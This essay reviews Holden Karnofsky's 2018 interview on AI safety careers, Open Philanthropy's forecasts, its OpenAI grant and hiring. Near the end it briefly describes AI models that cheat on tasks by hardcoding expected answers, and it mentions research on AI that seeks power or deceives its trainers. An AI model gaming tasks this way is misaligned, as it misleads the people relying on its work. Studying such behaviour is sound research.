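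Bioethics is a better comparison. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, with help from the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations among others. When courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were the available experts, and they had a lasting influence on the law. Muehlhauser guessed that donors played a major part in this for only $10 million to $20 million. Karnofsky hoped for almost exactly the same thing with AI, although people still argue about whether the bioethicists' influence was good.

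By contrast, advocates of cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines) sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists fought back. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists blocked cryonics supporters from joining their professional societies. When the US government launched a large nanotechnology programme in 2003, it largely left out Eric Drexler, who had started the field.

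In the interview, Karnofsky took this as a warning not to let media attention get ahead of the science. Muehlhauser was more cautious, because both fields might have stayed small because their central ideas were doubtful. AI safety has since had far more publicity than cryonics, and it kept growing. One likely reason is that leading AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took up the cause, so AI researchers never fully united against it.

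### Testing the 10% forecast

The figure came from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was only fairly confident that a thorough investigation would agree, but highly confident that it would give at least 1%. In a survey of leading AI researchers, the median year given for a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave these off-the-cuff guesses little weight and relied more on long conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers who were also close friends. He acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample, and that outsiders would have trouble evaluating a view based on undocumented discussions.

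Open Philanthropy called the forecast "very contentious". In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a team to examine the arguments for and against such beliefs. Joe Carlsmith, who joined in 2019 and later led the team, recalls the hypotheses it examined as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). The aim was to let a thoughtful person who didn't trust the staff or their advisers follow the reasoning, and either be persuaded or show them where they had gone wrong.

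The best-known result is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". She used estimates of how much computation a human brain does, including one by Carlsmith, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could do transformative work. Her anchors ranged from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up to all the computation evolution needed to produce brains. She then projected falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets to estimate when somebody could afford the training. Her median was around 2050, with somewhat more than a 10% chance by 2036. Tom Davidson, another member of the team, set aside the technical details and looked at how often ambitious research goals succeed after decades of trying. His central estimate was about an 8% chance by 2036.

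So two very different methods gave estimates close to Karnofsky's. The estimates weren't fully independent, since the people who made them worked for an organisation already committed to the cause. The methods also left plenty of room for judgement, and by 2022 Cotra had raised her estimate for 2036 to 35%.

Karnofsky's 2016 essay gives fairly concrete tests for transformative AI. AI would pass if it could, unaided, do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then transforms the world. It would also pass if it could do the work that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016, at about the same cost as people. A third way to pass would be through surveillance, weapons or other AI technology powerful enough to drive the transformation directly.

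By late 2026 AI had come a long way toward the first test. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is a scientific achievement of the highest order, but Claude had human help. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can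 check every step of a proof without waiting for laboratory experiments.

The same month METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend held, models would reach 160 hours, a month's work, in a little over nine months. But most of METR's tasks involve software, and somebody still needs to check the work of a model that fails half the time.

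The economy has changed much less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and describes the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large". Nothing like an industrial revolution has happened. But Karnofsky's detailed tests are about what AI can do, and firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so weak growth today is only modest evidence against the forecast.

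One event can't prove a forecast of "at least 10%" right or wrong, and ten years remain until 2036. Still, Karnofsky's forecast looks much better than those of the sceptics of 2016, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom he quoted as saying that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. After the past two years, it's hard to defend a probability for 2036 as low as 10%.

### How neglected the field is now

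The neglect was clear in 2015, when GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* found two main institutes, each with a budget of about $1 million a year, and a couple of newer groups. Even in 2018, Wiblin thought AI Impacts, one of the few organisations studying when AI might gain different abilities, had one or two people.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. His comparable figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the non-technical side grew fivefold in three years. Funding has grown too. Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of 2018 was $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2023 the British government put £100 million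 into a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single round.

Open Philanthropy helped to build the field, but it can't take credit for all this growth. ChatGPT, released in 2022, probably did more than any grant to get governments interested. The earlier funding provided people who were ready when that happened. The Georgetown center's founding director, Jason Matheny, went to work on technology and national security at the White House in 2021, much as the early bioethicists went on to advise commissions and courts.

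Governments have also passed laws. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

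So it's no longer true that almost nobody works on AI governance. But these state laws mostly deal with what companies must disclose and who checks it. They don't settle the question that worried Karnofsky most in 2018, which was what other countries should do if one gets far ahead and what they could agree on in advance. The danger that a small group might use AI to seize power inside a country has received serious attention only recently, some of it from former members of Carlsmith's team. And 1,100 people is still a small number for a technology that could change every country in the world. Someone looking for a neglected problem can still find one here, but they now have to look at particular questions rather than the field as a whole.

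### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy also tried to influence the people building AI. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined the board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership.

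Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership rather than the money. If transformative AI arrived early, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied risks. Leading laboratories also offered some of the field's most desirable jobs, so if they took safety seriously, young researchers would see it as a good career. Most of these laboratories belonged to companies that didn't need a philanthropist's money. OpenAI was an exception, and Karnofsky told Wiblin that Open Philanthropy "jumped at the opportunity".

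Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties was good, but it didn't make the decision any more independent. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Hoffman wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained the public approval of a funder known for worrying about AI, rather than money.

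In early 2018 OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors, alongside Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. He told Wiblin that the leadership was "genuinely and thoroughly, passionately committed to safety", although they had often disagreed with him about what that meant. He wouldn't say what he had personally achieved, because he thought a director shouldn't separate his own contribution from the organisation's.

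OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, the year Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board. ChatGPT then set off a race among the largest technology companies. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the alignment of very powerful AI, but the team broke up within a year when its leaders left. In 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, with the original nonprofit holding about a quarter of it.

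Critics say Open Philanthropy helped speed up the technology it feared. Its defenders reply that OpenAI already existed, had wealthy backers who had pledged $1 billion, and would most likely have raised commercial money a little sooner without the grant. They seem right that OpenAI would have survived, but Open Philanthropy provided nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in total donations. AI research also depends on luck, and a laboratory with more money can afford more failed experiments before it finds one that impresses investors.

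On the other side, Karnofsky correctly predicted that OpenAI could become extraordinarily important, which few people outside the field would have done in 2017. OpenAI also did useful alignment research in those years. Karnofsky's example in the interview was a method, developed with DeepMind, for training AI on human judgements of its behavior when nobody can write down the goal. But the paper describing it came out only three months after the grant, so Karnofsky's presence probably contributed little to it. The method later helped make ChatGPT polite and useful enough to be a hit, so it is hard to say whether it reduced the danger overall.

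The case for the grant therefore depends on what Karnofsky accomplished on the board, which confidentiality makes almost impossible for outsiders to judge. Later events suggest that a single director in 2018 had little to rely on except persuasion, since even a majority of the board was later unable to keep Altman out. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at the Georgetown center, joined the board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors, a majority, fired Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

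## The hiring round and the career advice, then and now

Helen Toner had been a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, the kind of post Karnofsky was advertising in 2018. Her later moves to a think tank and OpenAI's board are roughly what he hoped such a post would lead to. He wanted to hire a few people without much experience and teach them how Open Philanthropy weighs evidence. Some of them might then take over a question that nobody was studying full time.

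### Trials instead of interviews

Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that interviews are "incredibly unreliable". Open Philanthropy preferred to give candidates an assignment that was useful but not urgent, to see what working with them was like.

He wanted program officers who could lay out an argument systematically and whom other experts in the field already respected. He also wanted them to have breadth. In farm animal welfare, for example, the people who persuade individuals to go vegan often have little contact with the people who press companies to change. An officer from one group might keep funding it out of habit and never seriously consider the other.

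His biggest worry was that people hoping for a grant wouldn't be honest with the officer. He repeated a quip that philanthropists never tell a bad joke, because everybody laughs at all of them. An officer who is pushy or takes criticism badly will hear only praise. A trial assignment can show whether a candidate argues clearly, but it's a poor test of whether people will be honest with them, because the candidate has no money to give away yet.

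### The jobs on offer

Open Philanthropy advertised three specialist jobs on AI, one of which was to judge technical research agendas. Several groups were working on how to make AI safe, each focused on its own approach, and nobody was comparing the approaches full-time. Karnofsky wanted someone to understand what problem each group was trying to solve and how its solution might fail, then advise both researchers and Open Philanthropy on what to do next. When Wiblin asked whether anyone was qualified to do this, Karnofsky said that nobody really knew the answers, but he would trust someone who "lived and breathed this stuff" over himself.

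Another specialist would work on AI strategy, and the third would study AI timelines. The best evidence Karnofsky knew of on timelines came from surveys of AI researchers, but he didn't think building AI made someone good at forecasting it. Hardly anyone had looked carefully at questions such as how much computing power would match a human brain. He wanted a specialist who knew the science of forecasting and would give probabilities rather than a single date. Some people object that nobody can see 20 years ahead. Karnofsky thought this was a decent objection, and he had a contractor scoring old long-range predictions to find out how bad they were.

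He didn't necessarily expect to find these specialists straight away. The advertisements were partly meant to show what a generalist research analyst could become in a couple of years. Generalists would review evidence, such as evidence on how much better cage-free barns are for hens than battery cages. They would also estimate how much money a cause could put to good use, and question organisations that wanted grants. Recent graduates and experienced people were equally welcome. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum that year, Karnofsky warned that the work was often solitary and that not everyone had done it well enough to advance as they hoped.

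Open Philanthropy also wanted a lawyer and operations staff, mainly to speed up grants. It had put about $20 million into gene drives against malaria, but the paperwork took months. Karnofsky thought that if the grant brought the end of malaria forward, each day gained would save roughly a thousand lives.

### What the interview advises

The interview isn't a guide to AI policy careers. It doesn't tell listeners what to study, which government offices to join or how to get into a think tank. The advice in it comes to this:

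- Work full time on an important question that nobody owns, such as when AI will reach particular abilities.
- If you aren't ready for that, train as a generalist first.
- Consider doing the same work at a think tank or a university institute, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
- Among jobs that might do a similar amount of good, put a lot of weight on what you'd be excited to do for long enough to become world-class.
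- Expect jobs at the leading AI laboratories to help make safety a respectable career. (This is more a forecast than advice.)

In the question session, Karnofsky also suggested that people who wanted to become stronger candidates do something "objectively impressive", write a blog that shows how they think, or get to know people in effective altruism who might refer them.

### Five hires

Karnofsky expected to keep three to six generalists, and Open Philanthropy hired five. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019) describes the process. Applicants who passed a résumé screen took three paid tests at home and then had an interview. The last stage was a three-month trial in San Francisco with a salary and health insurance, plus three months' severance for anyone who didn't get an offer.

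More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission. Muehlhauser singles out the 58 who did best on the tests. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial, 12 took part, and four of them got jobs. It hired a fifth person without a trial because they had done so well on the tests.

So about one in twelve of the best test-takers got a job. Muehlhauser doesn't say how many people applied, but one applicant later put the number at "many hundreds". If it was 500, the acceptance rate was 1%.

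The time applicants spent can only be estimated. Twelve people working 40 hours a week for 13 weeks would have spent 6,240 hours. Three applicants who published their hours had each spent roughly 16 to 22 on the earlier stages, and at 20 hours each the top 58 would have spent another 1,160. Together, these come to about 1,500 hours per hire, or nearly nine months of full-time work, before counting anyone outside the top 58. That's a great deal of effort to fill five jobs, although Open Philanthropy paid for most of the time and the trial produced some useful research.

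Karnofsky had ended his pitch by telling listeners "you should all apply!", but the round favored people who already had connections. Of the 58, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none came from messages to strangers. Muehlhauser thought that three of the five people hired might well not have applied without personal encouragement.

He concluded that there were plenty of talented people but that Open Philanthropy was bad at identifying and using them. It usually took about two months of the trial to tell whether someone fitted the job. Much of the work was new, so there were no finished examples to show people, and the trial was more stressful than the organisers had realised. Open Philanthropy dropped the idea of running such large trials in the near future. In his case for AI careers, Karnofsky was right that important questions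 had nobody working on them, but that didn't mean an employer was ready to train and manage everyone who wanted to help.

Muehlhauser doesn't name the five hires, but Carlsmith was very probably one of them. His Open Philanthropy staff profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, gives 2018 as the year he arrived, and he recalls studying the effects of the cage-free campaigns as a trial employee, which matches the main project of that autumn's trial. He started full time in early 2019. Besides his work on timelines, he wrote about whether AI systems might seek power or deceive the people training them.

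That's almost exactly the path from generalist to specialist that Karnofsky had described. Cotra, who wrote the best-known timelines report, was already a research analyst when the round began. Muehlhauser had also been one, and later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Training generalists worked very well for Open Philanthropy, but it had room for only a few.

### A year of applications

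*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which a medical graduate published under a pseudonym in 2019, describes the same effective altruism (EA) job market from an applicant's side. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers before graduating. In twelve months the writer applied for 20 positions and got no offers, although three of the applications were never finished. The hours listed add up to 298, including 22 for the research analyst job at Open Philanthropy and 40 for one of its biosecurity grants, and only four of the 20 processes paid anything.

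The writer felt that the movement had gone from saying it urgently needed people to saying "we meant capable people. Not you." If the writer had known how stiff the competition was, they would have chosen applications more carefully and looked for other useful careers sooner.

Others replied with records of their own job searches. One had spent about 101 hours on seven applications and got a research post at the Future of Humanity Institute, but could afford to search that long only because they had savings and parents to fall back on. Another spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, plus a 60-hour paid trial, and got a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism after Open Philanthropy gave it their name. A third person pointed out that scientists looking for professorships also send out dozens of applications. Muehlhauser said he was sorry, and that Open Philanthropy didn't consider reading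 applications a waste of its time.

That last point is fair, but it leaves out that an employer benefits from every extra good candidate, while the burden of applying falls on each candidate. Karnofsky's call for everybody to apply was sensible recruiting, but it was less good as career advice for someone who had already been rejected ten times. These accounts show that excellent grades and strong motivation weren't enough, but they come from people who chose to post them, so they can't show what a typical search was like.

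### How the advice has aged

Karnofsky has changed his emphasis since 2018. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (2021), he said most people are wrong about where they'll be in ten years, so they shouldn't plan around a particular job at a particular organisation. He suggested they find out what they could be excellent at, such as management, research, software or working in a bureaucracy, and notice whether they're succeeding. He also advised them to be ready to move if a better use for the skill appears later, which may take savings and a willingness to accept a pay cut. He thought someone who did this would do more good than someone barely hanging on to a job the movement admires.

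In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, says that AI safety used to offer little except theory and persuasion. He says people can now join an organisation, get a manager and find out whether what they tried has worked.

One of his examples is models that cheat, for instance by writing an app that contains the expected answers instead of calculating them. A partial remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is fine, and tell it the opposite when people use it for real work. That way, the training doesn't teach it to cheat against instructions. An engineer can try this and measure how often the model still cheats, which is useful work that doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

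The advice to take on a question nobody else is working on is therefore still good, but fewer people need to follow it. Several organisations now study AI timelines, and most newcomers can join an existing team. The neglected questions are narrower than in 2018. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky mentions the questions of when it's acceptable to lie to an AI and how people could make an AI a promise it had reason to believe. He also knew of few people tracking how many users form intense relationships with AI companions.

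Training first as a generalist looks less attractive than it did. Finding and summarising studies was a large part of the 2018 job, and AI can now do much of it. There may also be less time for a long apprenticeship. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours' Zershaaneh Qureshi, the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd cites an estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark of a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Todd doesn't think everyone should plan for the fastest scenario, since a new graduate has much less influence today than a senior official. But he favours skills that AI will find hard to replace, such as management and judgement in messy situations. Generalists who learn to decide what to investigate and whether to believe the answer are still valuable.

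Karnofsky took his own advice about think tanks. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that he wanted colleagues who understood international affairs and weren't part of his usual network. The Future of Humanity Institute, the university institute he had suggested in 2018, closed in 2024. In the 2025 interview he said that people were perhaps putting slightly too much effort into policy, especially US federal policy, because the political climate was unfavorable. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois suggest that state policy was more promising.

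Getting into policy is easier to plan than it was. In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised its own technology policy fellowship, and programmes such as the Horizon Fellowship now place people in US government offices and think tanks. Todd says in the interview with Qureshi that people without a background in AI can get into policy, communications or operations within a few months. He recommends taking a short course, talking to many people at the organisations they'd like to join, and producing a piece of work to show employers.

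That seems optimistic as a general rule. Todd relies on surveys in which organisations say what kinds of staff they lack, and the 2018 round showed that an employer can badly want staff and still reject nearly all its applicants. McAleese's estimates imply that the non-technical side of AI safety gained only about 130 jobs a year worldwide between 2022 and 2025, while Open Philanthropy's 2018 round alone drew many hundreds of applicants for a handful of openings. Job growth has probably been faster since then, but public interest in AI has also grown faster. Someone trying to enter the field should set a limit on the job search and keep another good option open.

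Karnofsky's advice to favor personal fit has held up best. He gave it in 2018, 2021 and 2025, and it works even if he is wrong about which AI projects matter most. Estimates of a job's impact are too rough for a modest difference between two jobs to mean much, but a person can learn within a year or so whether they're good at the work.

### Working at AI companies

Karnofsky was right that AI labs would make safety a respectable career. Safety researchers now have well-paid jobs at the leading companies. But people who worry about AI disagree sharply about whether anyone should take those jobs, because the same companies are racing to build the technology.

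In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky begins his defence by arguing that too many of the companies in the AI race don't want to slow down at all. If Anthropic dropped out, he thinks these companies would be delighted and would hire some of its staff. Even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he would expect progress to slow only slightly. He therefore thinks critics are wrong to assume, as they often do, that every company would like to slow down but fears losing to the others, so that anyone who joins in makes the problem worse.

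He also thinks a leading company can do things that outsiders can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, compete for staff by behaving more responsibly, and publish what it learns from its own powerful models. As evidence that commitments matter, he says Anthropic's security team got more people after telling the company it needed them to meet the new safety policy. He doesn't think everyone should work at Anthropic. Because of his marriage, nobody would see him as neutral at a nonprofit, so he gave up less by joining than most people would.

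Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He was uncertain, but thought this might be the most useful thing he could do, and he still supported restraint in building more capable AI. He accepted company shares as part of his pay. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value, but admitted that the shares might still distort his judgement. A reader replied that someone in his position shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that a model is unsafe. That's a good objection, and being able to afford the loss only partly answers it.

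Yoshua Bengio takes the opposite view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in April 2026, he called it absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors. In October he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded staff to quit. His nonprofit, LawZero, is working on a different kind of system called Scientist AI. Critics doubt it can be ready in time, given how quickly the leading companies are moving and how much it costs to keep up with them.

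Karnofsky wants the world to slow down, yet he told 80,000 Hours that company safety policies should drop some of their promises to pause alone, because he thinks a lone pause would achieve little. An employee who agrees with him is betting that the company's safety work will do more good than its participation in the race does harm, and can't count on the company to stop if that bet is wrong. Bengio's side has a difficulty too, because if the most careful people resign and Karnofsky is right about the others, the same models will arrive almost as soon, with fewer people checking them.

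The case for staying is much stronger for some jobs than for others. Someone who invents an inexpensive way to detect deception can make every company's models safer if their employer publishes it. An engineer who mainly makes the next model more capable is speeding up the race, whatever their motives. Both should follow Karnofsky's 2021 advice to be ready to leave a comfortable job, though this is harder when most of their wealth is in the company's shares.
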